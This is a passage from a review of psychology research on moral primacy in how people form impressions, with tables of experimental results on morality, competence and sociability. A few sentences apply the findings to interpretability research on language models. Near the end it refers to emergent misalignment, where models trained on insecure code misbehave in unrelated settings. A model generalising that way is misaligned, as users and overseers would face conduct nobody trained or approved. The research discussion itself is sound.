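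In Study 3, the researchers looked for the reason by asking another 86 students to also rate how much of a threat the Ortandesi posed to Italy. Only morality affected the threat ratings and the overall impression. When the researchers controlled for perceived threat, the link between morality and the impression fell from .37 to .18 and was no longer statistically significant. This fits a common explanation of moral primacy, that people want to know above all whether others mean them harm. But the researchers measured threat and did not manipulate it, and a story about mass immigration may have put threat in the students' minds. Brambilla and colleagues suggest repeating the study without mentioning immigration.

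### Seeking information and revising impressions

People also seem to want moral information more than other kinds. Wojciszke and colleagues found that students gathering information for an overall impression were more interested in moral traits than in competence. In experiments from 2011 that Brambilla and colleagues describe, participants chose which traits to ask about before deciding whether a stranger deserved a generally positive opinion. They chose more moral traits than traits related to sociability or competence, whether the stranger was from their own group or another. They also tended to look for signs of immorality in particular.

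Findings like these led to the moral primacy model. The model proposes that moral information has more influence than information about competence or sociability at every stage of developing an impression, including when people change their minds (Luttrell, Sacchi and Brambilla, 2022, *Changing impressions in competence-oriented domains*).

Brambilla, Carraro and colleagues, in *Changing Impressions*, tested this stage in three experiments. Participants saw a photograph of a man with a sentence about him, such as that he had lied to his parents, and gave their impression. They then read a second sentence that pointed the other way, for example that he had been friendly with a colleague, and gave their impression again. Experiment 3 used a longer list of behaviours and asked how much participants would like to meet the man, interact with him and talk to him. All the scales ran from 1 to 7,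 and the average changes were:

| Experiment | Good news, moral | Good news, other | Bad news, moral | Bad news, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: morality and sociability (40 students) | +1.46 | +0.88 | −1.95 | −1.28 |
| 2: morality and competence (40 students) | +1.48 | +1.28 | −2.01 | −1.55 |
| 3: morality and competence (267 young adults) | +0.51 | +0.04 | −0.77 | −0.22 |

News about the man's morality changed impressions of him more than news about his competence in every comparison. In Experiment 3, participants also found moral behaviour more informative about his intentions than competent or incompetent behaviour (3.94 against 2.85), and this partly accounted for the larger change.

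The first impressions, formed before the second sentence, were less one-sided, and morality clearly outweighed competence only when the information was bad. In Experiment 2, a man who had done something moral made no better an impression than a man who had done something competent (4.58 and 4.54), while an immoral man made a worse impression than an incompetent one (3.67 and 4.13). The pattern was the same in Experiment 3.

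### Why immoral acts count for more

The usual explanation is that honest people rarely steal, whereas thieves behave honestly most of the time. Suppose an honest person who finds unattended money takes it 1% of the time, and a dishonest person takes it 20% of the time. The dishonest person is 20 times as likely to take the money, so taking it is strong evidence of dishonesty. But the honest person is only about 1.24 times as likely to leave it (99% against 80%), so leaving it is almost no evidence of honesty. The reverse is true of ability, because a poor pianist cannot play a difficult sonata by accident, while a good one can sometimes play badly. *Negativity and positivity effects in person perception and inference* (1992) reports two experiments with 190 undergraduates that supported this explanation. Bad behaviour was more informative about morality, and good behaviour was more informative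 about ability.

Studies of changing impressions give this explanation only mixed support. In the updating experiments, Brambilla and colleagues found no reliable evidence that morality's larger effect on impressions was more pronounced for bad news than for good, although the differences in the table are slightly larger for bad news. If immoral acts were informative because they are rare, participants' ratings of how common each behaviour was should have explained the effect, but they did not.

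In *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) found what looks like the opposite, that people hold bad impressions of others less firmly than good ones. Participants predicted how many electric shocks a fictional person would give someone else for money. After every three decisions, they rated the person from "nasty" to "nice" and said how confident they were. They rated people who gave shocks for less money as nastier, but they were less confident in these ratings than in the "nice" ones, and their predictions about these people fluctuated more. Siegel and colleagues argue that this flexibility helps people forgive when a bad first impression turns out to be wrong.

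Todorov's (2018) commentary, *Flexible updating of beliefs in order to forgive*, accepts both that a single immoral act is often enough to make us think someone morally unworthy and that we are more open to revising that belief than a belief in someone's goodness. The example of the unattended money may help explain why this could be reasonable. The dishonest person sometimes takes the money but usually doesn't, so their next move is harder to predict than the honest person's. One bad act could therefore greatly worsen our impression of someone while leaving it open to change.

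People are less forgiving in their general beliefs about character. In *Once Dishonest, Always Dishonest?*, participants rated moral characteristics as more lasting (6.24) than competence (5.86) or sociability (5.19), and as more revealing of a person's true nature. These ratings cover morality as a whole, not badness in particular, so they don't contradict Siegel and colleagues. Still, a writer who shares these beliefs may portray a liar as permanently dishonest, even if that writer would think better of a real liar who behaved well for a month.

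### When competence counts for more

Work is the most obvious place for moral primacy to fail. In pilot studies, Luttrell and colleagues found that people said they would put competence before morality when hiring someone. But when the researchers ran three experiments in which participants learned something new about a job candidate, impressions of the candidate and willingness to hire him both changed more when he turned out to be immoral than when he turned out to be incompetent. When the new information was good, morality had no reliable advantage. This agrees with the first impressions in the updating experiments, and suggests that morality outweighs competence mainly because immorality damages impressions more than incompetence does.

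People with recruiting experience, by contrast, leaned towards competence over morality. Fousiani, Van Prooijen and Armenta (2022), in *Appearing competent or moral?*, surveyed 260 of them, most of them British. On a scale from 1 (a moral candidate suits us better) to 7 (a competent candidate suits us better), they averaged 5.09, even though the instructions told them to think of candidates who already met the requirements of the job. The preference for competence was slightly stronger in organisations more concerned with making good deals (a correlation of .23) and slightly weaker in those more concerned with good relationships (−.19). In two preregistered experiments, moral candidates seemed more suitable when the organisation cared about relationships. Competent candidates seemed more suitable when it cared about gains, but only in one of the two experiments.

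MarketingProfs' *Do consumers care more about businesses competence or morality* summarises five studies by Amna Kirmani and colleagues, in which consumers choosing among service providers generally valued competence more than morality. This preference was weaker when the less competent provider seemed to be an underdog.

The strongest evidence against moral primacy comes from *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis* (Stasiuk, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 413 Polish participants read about a financial advisor, a car mechanic or a physician who either solved a client's problem or made a mistake, and who wanted either to help the client or to make money. On a scale from −5 to 5, success raised the overall impression by 3.8 to 4.4 points compared with failure, while a helpful motive raised it by 1.7 to 2.9 points compared with a selfish one. The impression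 was positive when the expert succeeded and negative when the expert failed, whatever the motive.

These two pieces of information, however, differed in strength. The financial advisor's mistake lowered ratings of his competence by 4.05 points, while his profit motive lowered ratings of his morality by only 2.73, to just above the midpoint. Many people may consider money a normal reason to work. The physician is a fairer test because the two changes were nearly the same size (5.10 and 4.71). Success still counted for more, 4.37 points against 2.92, but the gap was narrower. The unequal strength of the information therefore explains some of the reversal, but apparently not all of it.

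The participants' ratings complicate the result further. Across the three experiments, the experts' perceived morality predicted the overall impression at least as well as their perceived competence did (.55 and .44). This is possible because participants rated experts who made mistakes as less moral, even though the texts said that all of them had examined the problem carefully. They also rated profit-seekers as less competent on the whole. Similarly, Stellar and Willer found that moral information changed judgments of competence. *If Immoral Then Unable* (2026), which reports four experiments with 1,418 participants, describes such generalisations between morality and ability as asymmetric. A fact about someone's conduct can therefore affect an impression through both perceived morality and perceived competence, so the size of its effect is not a measure of how much either trait weighs.

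It is unclear how far these results apply outside the West, because the studies drew largely on people in Europe and the United States, many of them students. The studies are also not all independent, since Sacchi and Brambilla worked on those about groups, information seeking, updating and job candidates. But Goodwin and colleagues separately reached a similar conclusion with different methods, so the basic finding is unlikely to depend on one laboratory's materials.

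### Whether a global impression is already a moral judgment

Moral primacy could result from how people interpret the question. If someone asks whether your impression of a man is positive or negative, you may take this to mean "Is he a good person?" Honesty would then predict the answer better than wit because the question was partly about honesty. The experiment on information seeking is especially open to this objection, since its question was whether a stranger *deserved* a positive opinion.

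If the objection is right, morality's lead should shrink when researchers ask about something else, such as how much people like someone. Stasiuk and colleagues describe four studies in which Melnikoff and Bailey found that liking for moral people depended on one's goals. For example, whether people liked an honest spy more than a dishonest one depended on whether they benefited from the spy's honesty. Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2018) replied in *Morality traits still dominate in forming impressions of others* that liking, in the sense of warm feelings, is not the same as a global impression. The reply is a fair defence of the original claim, but if moral primacy holds for global impressions and not always for liking, then the choice of question accounts for part of the effect.

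Luttrell and colleagues found a similar decline within their own experiments. Immorality affected general impressions of the candidate more than judgments specific to hiring, and it did not consistently affect evaluations of him as an employee. The extreme case is Stasiuk and colleagues' study of experts, where competence outweighed morality in the "global impression." Two of the three questions in that measure were whether participants would use the expert and whether they would recommend him to others, so the result partly reflects whom people would hire, not just what they think of the person.

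But the objection doesn't explain all the results. The third updating experiment asked people only about their wish to meet a man, interact with him and talk to him, none of which is a judgment of his character. Moral information still changed their answers more than information about competence did, by about half a standard deviation, whether the information was good or bad. Immorality also reduced willingness to hire a candidate more than incompetence did, and that isn't a moral judgment either. The most reasonable conclusion is that people give morality extra weight when they decide whether they want anything to do with someone, that asking for a "global impression" exaggerates this weight, and that a specific task can cancel or reverse it.

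The overlap between "good" and "moral" will also affect any search for these scales inside a language model. "A bad person" usually means someone of bad character, whereas "a bad mechanic" more likely means one who can't fix cars. Researchers who find a direction that separates good people from bad people should therefore check whether it also separates good mechanics from bad ones, as a general evaluative axis would.

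## How moral character changes the value of other traits

One trait may change how much another is worth, and average weights can hide this. People value skill in a surgeon, but few would want a burglar to be more skilful. If people generally judge others this way, no single weight for competence can be right for everyone they judge, and an overall impression is more than an average of separate traits.

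### Intentions and the means to carry them out

Landy and colleagues explain such cases with a functional account, based on what each kind of trait helps people learn about others. Fiske and colleagues took warmth as the sign of a stranger's intentions, but Landy and colleagues assign this function to morality alone. Competence shows how likely people are to achieve their aims by their own efforts, and sociability shows how likely they are to get help from others. A charming person can recruit allies for a charity or for a fraud. As evidence, they cite findings that extroverts had larger social networks and that people found well-connected opponents more intimidating. Stellar and Willer (2018) also describe morality as evidence of intentions, with a different function from competence.

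One way to write the argument is as a formula. Let *g* be how good or bad a person's aims are for us, and let *p* be the probability that the person achieves them. What we can expect from the person is then

*V* = *g* × *p*

Suppose a con artist's success would lose us 10 points and a doctor's would gain us 10. If each has a 30% chance of success, the con artist is worth −3 to us and the doctor +3. Doubling their chances changes these values to −6 and +6. Better aims (a higher *g*) always improve *V*, but better means (a higher *p*) improve it only if the aims are good.

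Landy and colleagues derive two predictions from this reasoning. The morality dominance hypothesis is that moral traits always improve an impression and immoral traits always worsen it. The morality dependence hypothesis is that competence and sociability improve impressions of moral people, but improve impressions of immoral people less or even worsen them. The formula implies only the stronger version, in which competence and sociability worsen impressions of immoral people. But competence may also have value apart from a person's bad aims, since a con artist could be a capable parent. For this reason, Landy and colleagues mostly predicted the weaker version, in which these traits still improve impressions of immoral people, but by less.

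There was already some evidence for both hypotheses. Peeters (1992) found that people wanted their friends to be industrious and practical and their enemies not to be, but wanted friends and enemies alike to be trustworthy and tolerant. Wojciszke and colleagues had found that competence worsened impressions of fictional wrongdoers, but the competent characters in their experiment also succeeded at what they tried to do. For example, a competent character named Andrew stopped to help a woman whose car had broken down and got it running again. Participants may have been judging the results rather than the ability, so Landy and colleagues left outcomes out of their experiments.

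### Impressions of competent wrongdoers

The 99 undergraduates in Study 2 gave their overall impressions of 128 imaginary people. Each person was described with one word for morality (such as "honest" or "unprincipled") and one for sociability or competence (such as "unfriendly" or "skillful").

Study 3 used stories instead of words, with 640 online participants. Each participant read five stories about people who all had moral goals or all had immoral ones. The moral and immoral versions of each story were as similar as possible. For example, a hacker tried to break into a bank's computers either to steal from the bank or to help it find its weaknesses. Each story also described how sociable or how competent the person was, but not whether the plan worked.

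Landy (2015), in *Morality, Sociability, and Competence*, a doctoral dissertation that covers the same experiments, gives the average impressions. On this scale, −4 is extremely negative, 0 is neutral and 4 is extremely positive:

| Study | Person | Sociable | Unsociable | *d* | Competent | Incompetent | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Moral | 2.59 | 0.27 | 1.97 | 2.56 | 0.37 | 1.88 |
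| 2 | Immoral | −1.40 | −2.56 | 1.12 | −1.34 | −2.71 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Moral | 1.41 | 0.14 | 1.03 | 1.94 | −0.01 | 1.63 |
| 3 | Immoral | −2.45 | −2.90 | 0.40 | −2.53 | −2.69 | 0.14 |

The columns marked *d* show the size of each difference relative to how much individual ratings vary. For two groups of about the same size, with averages *M*₁ and *M*₂ and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the formula is

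*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / √[(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / 2]

In Study 3, competent wrongdoers, such as the skilled hacker who wants to rob the bank, received an average impression rating of −2.53 (SD = 1.20), while incompetent wrongdoers averaged −2.69 (SD = 1.13). Dividing the difference of 0.16 by the typical spread of about 1.17 gives a *d* of 0.14, so the two sets of ratings overlap almost completely. Among people with moral goals, *d* is 1.95 / 1.20, or 1.63, so a competent person made a far better impression than an incompetent one.

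The values for Study 2 are not directly comparable with these because every student in that study rated every combination, and a *d* for repeated ratings usually depends on how much the change varies from one rater to another. Comparisons within each study are more useful, and in all four cases, competence or sociability improved ratings of moral people more than ratings of immoral people.

Morality also determined whether the impression was positive or negative, except in Study 3, where people with moral goals and no competence made a neutral impression. These results support morality dominance and the weaker version of morality dependence. They don't support the strong version, because competence and sociability still improved impressions of immoral people in both studies, though competence did so only slightly in Study 3.

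Participants in Study 3 also rated how likely each person was to have succeeded. Competence raised these ratings by 2.92 points on a nine-point scale. Each additional point of expected success was associated with an impression about 0.61 points better if the person's goal was moral and 0.26 points better if it was immoral. Expected success can therefore account for about 1.8 points of competence's effect on impressions of moral people (2.92 × 0.61) and 0.8 points for immoral people (2.92 × 0.26).

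The smaller figure for immoral people fits the weaker hypothesis, but it is odd that it is positive at all. If people care about success because of what it would mean for others, they should think worse of a con artist who will probably get the money. Perhaps participants admired the skill anyway. Participants who already thought better of a character may also have given that character better odds, since the researchers measured expected success and did not manipulate it.

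The table also shows that, in Study 2, being moral added 3.99 points to impressions of a sociable person but only 2.83 to impressions of an unsociable one, so one could say that the value of morality depends on sociability. Landy and colleagues raise this objection and reply that impressions of sociable people could be good or bad, depending on their morality, while impressions of moral people were nearly always good. The formula *V* = *g* × *p* supports their reply. The size of each effect depends on the other quantity, but a probability cannot be negative, so only bad aims can turn an advantage into a disadvantage.

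Competent wrongdoers would also help distinguish a moral axis from a general evaluative one, including inside a language model. A skilled crook should score higher than a clumsy one on a general evaluative axis, as in the students' overall impressions, but about the same on a purely moral axis. However, ability does affect people's moral judgments somewhat.

### When competence and charm count against someone

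In Study 4, Landy and colleagues told 113 undergraduates about one side of an acquaintance's reputation and asked what they would prefer the person's other traits to be. For example, they asked whether students would prefer an untrustworthy person to be intelligent or unintelligent. On a scale from −4 to 4, the students preferred moral acquaintances to be sociable (2.07) and competent (2.46), and immoral acquaintances to be unsociable (−0.84) and incompetent (−1.39). They always preferred people to be moral, though less strongly if the person was incompetent (1.54) than competent (2.91). This pattern is the strong version of morality dependence, and the averages agree well with the formula.

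Not every student fit the average pattern. Landy found that 51 of the 113, fewer than half, had average preferences on the predicted side of neutral in all eight conditions. That is still far more than random answers would produce.

The students might also have been thinking about justice. Someone could want a liar to be unpopular and untalented because liars don't deserve the rewards of popularity and talent. Study 5 therefore asked 225 online participants about impressions instead. They read about a man called Mike. In one version he was extremely dishonest, had invented sexual harassment charges to get a colleague fired and had enjoyed cheating on many girlfriends. In another he was slightly dishonest, had exaggerated a colleague's laziness and regretted having once cheated. In the third he was honest, faithful and helpful to a colleague. Participants then said how their impression would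 change if they learned that he had various other traits. The average changes, on a scale from −4 to 4, were:

| If Mike were also | Very immoral Mike | Slightly immoral Mike | Moral Mike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | −0.43 | +0.46 | +1.02 |
| Unsociable | −0.99 | −0.82 | −1.00 |
| Competent | −0.28 | +0.72 | +1.47 |
| Incompetent | −1.07 | −0.89 | −1.13 |

Sociability made the very immoral Mike look worse. Competence seemed to do the same, but its effect was not statistically significant (*p* = .073). *Moral Character*, by some of the same researchers, nevertheless describes both effects as significant.

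The table also shows that incompetence hurt the very immoral Mike more than competence did, and unsociability hurt him more than sociability did. Participants apparently expected to think worse of him whatever they learned. They still judged a competent immoral person less harshly than an incompetent one, as in Studies 2 and 3, so Study 5 only partly supports the idea that ability makes a bad person seem worse.

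Study 6 tested whether any good quality loses its value in a bad person. This seemed possible because the filler traits in Study 5, such as "artistic" and "adventurous", had shown a weaker form of the same pattern. Another 250 participants read about someone who was extremely honest, dishonest, compassionate or uncompassionate, then said how their impression would change if they learned about the person's sociability, competence or other moral qualities. Learning that a dishonest person was compassionate, or that an uncompassionate person was honest, improved the expected impression by about half a point (0.53, *d* = .44). Learning that the immoral person was sociable or competent made no reliable difference (0.09 and 0.15).

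So an immoral person's competence clearly counted against them only in Study 4, and their sociability did so in Studies 4 and 5. The immoral people in Study 6 made almost as bad a first impression as the very immoral Mike (11 versus 10 on a scale from 0 to 100), yet neither trait counted against them. Studies 5 and 6 also asked people to predict how their own impressions would change, which they may not do accurately.

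This pattern seems to arise mainly because people are answering two different questions. When asked what they would prefer, they think about consequences, and an untrustworthy acquaintance is safer if also incompetent. But when asked for an impression, they partly evaluate the person's qualities, and incompetence is still a fault. The strong version of morality dependence is therefore better established for what people want from others than for what they think of them.

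Study 6 provides good evidence that honesty and compassion improve impressions even of bad people. The finding does not extend to every moral trait, since dedication makes a Nazi look worse.

### Preferring a dishonest spy

Melnikoff and Bailey's four experiments from 2018, in which liking for moral people depended on one's goals, were a direct challenge to the dominance hypothesis. *Moral Character* describes them in detail:

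- Participants playing a prosecuting attorney preferred a merciless juror to a merciful one. They also liked the merciless juror more, both when asked directly and on an implicit measure, which infers attitudes indirectly.
- In a spying game, participants preferred a dishonest spy for their own side and liked that spy more than an honest one. Those who chose a spy for the other side preferred the honest spy.
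- Men in a committed relationship liked a faithful woman more than an unfaithful one. The difference was smaller among men who were not in a committed relationship.
- Some participants had divided money selfishly in an earlier game, and a third party might now reward or punish them. They preferred a third party who did not care about fairness, while those who had shared fairly or generously preferred one who did.

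The second experiment is the most striking. According to the World Economic Forum's *There's a strange paradox around liking people who are immoral* (2018), participants viewed the untrustworthy spy more positively while considering that spy more immoral. People can evidently keep a moral judgment separate from a favourable attitude. A useful liar, like the skilled crook, therefore rates differently on a moral axis than on a general evaluative one.

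*Reply to Melnikoff and Bailey*, by Landy, Piazza and Goodwin, objected to three of the experiments but accepted the fourth as important. According to Melnikoff and Bailey's own checks, mercy was more a matter of warmth than of morality. The dishonest spy was also the more effective one, and he was serving a good cause, since he worked for the CIA against the Islamic State group. In the third experiment, the direct and implicit measures gave conflicting results.

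The objection about the spy is weaker than it looks, because Melnikoff and Bailey's point was that people like immorality when it serves their own purposes. The functional account holds that people value morality because those with good intentions are usually good for us. A dishonest spy on our own side is an exception, since the dishonesty harms only our opponents. In the formula, *g* stands for how good someone's aims are for us, which usually, but not always, goes along with morality. The experiment therefore contradicts the claim that moral traits are always positive, but it fits the reasoning that led to the claim.

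### Friendship and the narrower claim

Landy and colleagues base their main defence on other measures in the same data. Melnikoff and Bailey had also asked participants in the first two experiments whom they would rather have as a friend. Even the prosecutors chose the merciful juror, though by a smaller margin than the defence attorneys. In the spying game, participants preferred the honest spy as a friend, whichever side they were choosing for. Landy and colleagues argue that wanting someone as a friend is much closer to a global impression than liking them is.

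These answers show that the preference for immoral people was limited to a particular role. They don't quite establish that morality is valuable regardless of goals, because friendship has goals of its own. We confide in friends and rely on them, so a liar makes a poor friend even if the same liar makes a good spy. Melnikoff and Bailey could accept all the friendship results and say that participants had switched goals. Asking for a global impression with no role attached would be a better test, although participants might still have a goal in mind when they answered.

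The distinction between preferences and impressions also applies to Study 4, which provided the clearest evidence that competence counts against immoral people. If the preferences for a juror or a spy in Melnikoff and Bailey's results are poor evidence about global impressions, then so are the preferences in Study 4.

In their reply, Landy and colleagues amended the hypothesis to state that people judge morality positively as long as they see themselves as pursuing moral ends. They had speculated in 2016 that people who consider themselves immoral might not want others to be moral, and the selfish players in the fourth experiment seemed to confirm this. They expect such exceptions to be rare, because most people think of themselves as highly moral. *Moral Character* adds that even prisoners convicted of violent crimes see themselves this way.

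But this amendment doesn't explain the other experiments well, because people can find someone else's immorality useful without seeing themselves as immoral. A prosecutor who wants a merciless juror may believe that a conviction would be just, and participants spying on the Islamic State group presumably thought they were on the right side.

*Moral Character* describes the original wording, in which moral traits were always positive and immoral ones always negative, as "too broad" and replaces it with two claims. The first is that people value moral traits whatever other traits a person has, while the value of competence and sociability depends on the person's morality. The second is that moral traits almost always improve global impressions, and improve them more than competence or sociability does. Neither claim implies that people will like, hire or choose the more moral person in every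 situation.

The first claim is well supported for honesty and compassion. The second is less certain, because competence mattered more than morality in people's impressions of experts at work. Both claims are consistent with the spy and juror experiments.

### The dislike of moral rebels

Disliking someone for being too good would be a different kind of exception. In an experiment by Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), which *Moral Character* describes, white participants did a task in which the evidence pointed to an African American man as the culprit in a robbery. Most of them picked him. They were then told, falsely, that another participant had refused to do the task because it was racist. They judged this "moral rebel" negatively, whereas people who had only observed the task judged the rebel quite positively.

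Monin and colleagues' explanation is that the rebel's refusal implied a criticism of everyone who had gone along with the task. If so, people sometimes dislike morality in others because it makes them look bad by comparison.

*Moral Character* disputes that participants were reacting to morality. In a later study in the same series, people who had done the task gave the rebel low ratings for morality. They may have thought that the rebel was showing off, or that the rebel had mistaken a test of prejudice for an expression of prejudice. Observers had less reason to think about what the task meant and may have found the accusation more convincing. In 2016, Landy and colleagues had similarly suggested that people resent the claim to be moral rather than the moral trait itself.

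The low ratings don't settle this, however, because the dislike could have caused them. Someone who feels accused of racism has a motive to decide that the accuser is self-righteous, and would then rate the accuser as less moral. A better test would measure what people think of the rebel's character before they do the task themselves, and then see whether doing it changes their opinion. The present evidence on moral rebels clearly shows that people can dislike a moral act that reflects badly on them, but it is doubtful whether it shows them disliking someone they consider moral.

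## What judgments of moral character predict

In most of the experiments described so far, participants said what they thought of someone, or whom they would want as a friend, and rarely had to act on their answers. Psychologists also write that morality predicts behaviour, which can mean either that people treat someone better if they think the person is moral, or that someone who has behaved well will go on doing so. A related claim is that people see a change in someone's morals as a change in who that person is. Only the claim about continued good behaviour concerns people's actual character. The other two concern what observers do and believe, and could be true even if moral character did not exist.

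### How people treat those they consider moral

Pagliaro, Brambilla and colleagues (2013), in *Initial Impressions Determine Behaviours*, told 79 school teachers and employees about a new school manager, their prospective boss, who was described as high or low in morality and high or low in competence. The manager's morality rather than competence determined participants' first emotional response, which accounted for how willing they were to help the manager settle in, both at work and socially. Recruiters, by contrast, leaned towards competent candidates, perhaps because they were choosing someone for a job, whereas the participants would have to work with the person already appointed.

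Brambilla, Sacchi and colleagues (2013), in *Morality and intergroup relations*, ran three experiments on contact with a stranger. Italian students saw a photograph of a 28-year-old man, either an Italian called Daniele or an Indian called Durjana, with a table that scored him high or low on honesty, sincerity and trustworthiness. Study 2 added scores for competence and Study 3 added scores for sociability. Students then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to cooperate with the man, avoid him, argue with him and so on. Higher averages mean more willingness to deal with him:

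| Study | Trait | High | Low | *η*ₚ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (83 students) | Morality | 6.30 | 3.87 | .53 |
| 2 (165 students) | Morality | 6.12 | 3.97 | .46 |
| 2 | Competence | 5.14 | 4.95 | .01 |
| 3 (108 students) | Morality | 6.15 | 4.56 | .30 |
| 3 | Sociability | 5.58 | 5.13 | .03 |

The last column is partial eta squared, the share of the variance in the answers that a trait explains after setting aside the other factors in the experiment. For a trait with two levels, it follows from the test statistic *F* and the error degrees of freedom:

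*η*ₚ² = *F* / (*F* + df)

For morality in Study 2, this is 134.67 / (134.67 + 156), or .46. The effects of competence and sociability were not statistically significant.

These experiments avoid one weakness of the study of financial advisors and mechanics, where the information about competence was stronger than the information about morality. Here the table changed both ratings by similar amounts, from 2.12 to 6.44 for the man's competence and from 2.07 to 5.95 for his morality, so competence had, if anything, a slight advantage. But the questions favoured morality, because six of the seven asked about confronting, opposing, arguing with or avoiding the man, and only one asked about cooperating with him. Students choosing a partner for a group project might have cared more about his competence.

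In a follow-up with 125 participants, those who read nothing about the man's morals averaged 3.90, compared with 4.85 for those who read that he was moral and 2.88 for those who read that he was immoral. Honesty therefore attracted people about as much as dishonesty put them off, whereas in the studies of first impressions, immorality accounted for most of the effect.

Students' reasons for avoiding the immoral man depended on whether he was Indian or Italian. They saw an immoral Indian mainly as a threat to Italians' safety (3.91, against 1.67 for threat to Italians' image) and an immoral Italian mainly as a threat to Italians' image (4.43, against 3.57 for safety). In all three experiments, the threat to safety statistically accounted for some or all of morality's effect on willingness to deal with the Indian, and the threat to image did the same for the Italian. The functional account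 emphasizes what a person might do to us, so it explains the response to the Indian better than the response to the Italian. As in the earlier study of the Ortandesi, the researchers measured threat rather than manipulated it, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain.

All these results are about intentions. *The primacy of morality in impression development*, a review by Brambilla, Sacchi and colleagues (2021), concludes that moral information has "a dominant role in predicting people's behavioral reactions" to others. The best test of this using a measure closer to behaviour found a much smaller effect.

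Prati, Moscatelli and colleagues (2018), in *The Central Role of Morality in Perceived Humanness and Unselfish Behaviors*, gave Italian students one-line descriptions of people. Paul, for example, was highly honest, not very sociable and highly intelligent. In Study 1, with 242 students, morality again increased willingness to approach the person, but only from 3.47 to 3.84 on a seven-point scale (*η*² = .025). Each trait was described with one adjective instead of the three used in the experiments with Daniele and Durjana, but this weaker information probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the results.

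In Study 2, 187 students played a choice game with the person described. On each turn, the student picked one of several objects, such as one yellow umbrella and two green ones, and the other player would then pick from the rest. Taking the yellow umbrella leaves the other player no real choice, so a considerate player takes a green one. Over 28 such turns, students made the considerate choice an average of 15.48 times (55%) for a moral partner and 13.94 times (50%) for an immoral one (*η*² = .040). Competence and sociability made no reliable difference. Morality therefore mattered most, as the review claims, but it changed fewer than two choices in 28, and the students only imagined taking the objects home.

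The same students also rated their overall impression of the person. Morality explained 42% of the variance in those ratings, about ten times as much as in the choices. This may be partly because how considerately people act depends on their own habits as well as on whom they are dealing with. An experiment on impressions can therefore greatly overstate how differently people will treat a liar and an honest person.

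Prati and colleagues tested whether people treat moral others better because they see them as more fully human. Their main measure was how often students thought a person would feel emotions that people regard as uniquely human, such as hope, admiration and regret. Students attributed more of these emotions to moral people in both studies (4.29 against 3.36 in Study 1, *η*² = .211). This accounted statistically for their more considerate choices towards moral people, even after the researchers controlled for overall impressions and for whether students expected the favour to be returned. But two of the six emotions were regret and remorse. People would expect an honest person to feel more remorse than a dishonest one, so the measure partly repeats the information about morality.

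### Whether moral conduct is consistent

A person's past behaviour might predict later behaviour in two ways, which *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019) calls stability and consistency. Never cheating on tests, year after year, is an example of stability, while not cheating on tests, at cards or on a spouse is an example of consistency.

The distinction matters because the best-known sceptics about character, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris, accept stability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), they accept that many people have "local" traits, such as being temperate when eating at home, and deny only that most people have "global" traits that hold across very different situations. They rely on experiments in which small changes in circumstances had large effects on behaviour. In a 1969 experiment,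 participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. 70% of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7% of those beside a stranger who did nothing. In another experiment, 88% of people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped someone pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who had not found one. Other researchers had trouble replicating this second result.

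These experiments show that situations strongly affect behaviour, but people can still differ in stable ways. *Agreement on the perception of moral character* argues that evidence for character has to come from whether the same people consistently behave better than others, not from how much everyone's behaviour changes. For example, a stranger's silence could make all of us less helpful, and the most helpful person could still be more helpful than the rest.

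Hartshorne and May's correlation between children's honesty in two situations is relevant evidence, and it is low, at about .20. *Moral Character* reports much higher correlations for Meindl and colleagues' college students. A trait at one moment correlated between .35 and .74 with the same trait later that day, and a trait in one half of the study correlated between .66 and .97 with the same trait in the other half.

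The halves correlate more strongly than single moments do because passing influences, such as tiredness or a rude customer, mostly cancel out in an average. Suppose a lasting tendency has a variance of 1 across people and the passing influences on a single act have a variance of 4. Two single acts share only the tendency, so they correlate at 1 / (1 + 4) = .20. Averaging 20 acts reduces the variance from passing influences to 4 / 20 = 0.2, so two such averages correlate at 1 / (1 + 0.2) = .83, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

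This doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies, since even reports of single moments in Meindl and colleagues' study correlated more strongly than .20. Hartshorne and May observed children in different settings, such as a test and a game, whereas the college students reported on themselves. Two reports from the same day may reflect the same mood, company and flattering view of oneself.

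Averaging also has a limit when the acts are of different kinds. Suppose that cheating on tests and cheating at games each have a stable cause of their own, as well as a general dishonesty behind both. Let the general part have a variance of 1, the part specific to each kind of cheating 1, and the passing part 3. A single test and a single game still correlate at 1 / 5 = .20. But the average of 20 tests and the average of 20 games correlate at only

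1 / (1 + 1 + 3/20) = .47

and no number of tests and games can take the figure above .50. A correlation of .20 between single acts is thus compatible with a strong general character or a fairly weak one. To tell which, researchers would need many observations in each kind of situation. The same limit would apply to inferences from thousands of examples of insecure code to conduct outside programming, if people's behaviour were the guide.

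*Eavesdropping on Character* (Bollich et al., 2015), which the sceptic Doris co-wrote, used recordings instead of self-reports. Its 186 participants wore a device that recorded automatically for up to 50 seconds every 9 to 18 minutes, over one or two weekends. Three coders listened to each of the 19,063 clips that contained speech and noted whether the wearer did any of 14 things, such as apologising, offering help, bragging or blaming someone.

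Some participants wore the device on two weekends. The correlation in moral conduct between weekends averaged .47 for 11 arthritis patients (four weeks apart) and .52 for 73 adults in a meditation trial (about ten weeks apart). Moral conduct was at least as stable as habits of speech with no moral content, such as how often people say "the" or mention numbers, for which the correlations averaged .26 and .45.

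Correlations for individual behaviours varied widely around the averages. In the larger group, apologising correlated .84 between weekends and complaining .78, but gratitude correlated only .05 and bragging .01. *Moral Character* cites this study for correlations above .47 and includes gratitude among the behaviours, which overstates the findings. Some behaviours were too rare or too hard to hear to count reliably. Bollich and colleagues also note that stable circumstances could produce stable conduct, since someone with a frustrating job may complain every week without being prone to complaining. Audio recordings also miss silent cheating, so the study provides little evidence about honesty, the trait on which moral primacy most depends.

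The most useful figure for judging whether moral character explains emergent misalignment is the average correlation between the 14 behaviours, which was only .26, ignoring the sign. Each person had fairly steady habits, but knowing one of them was a poor guide to the others. These results are good evidence that habits are stable, but much weaker evidence that vices go together.

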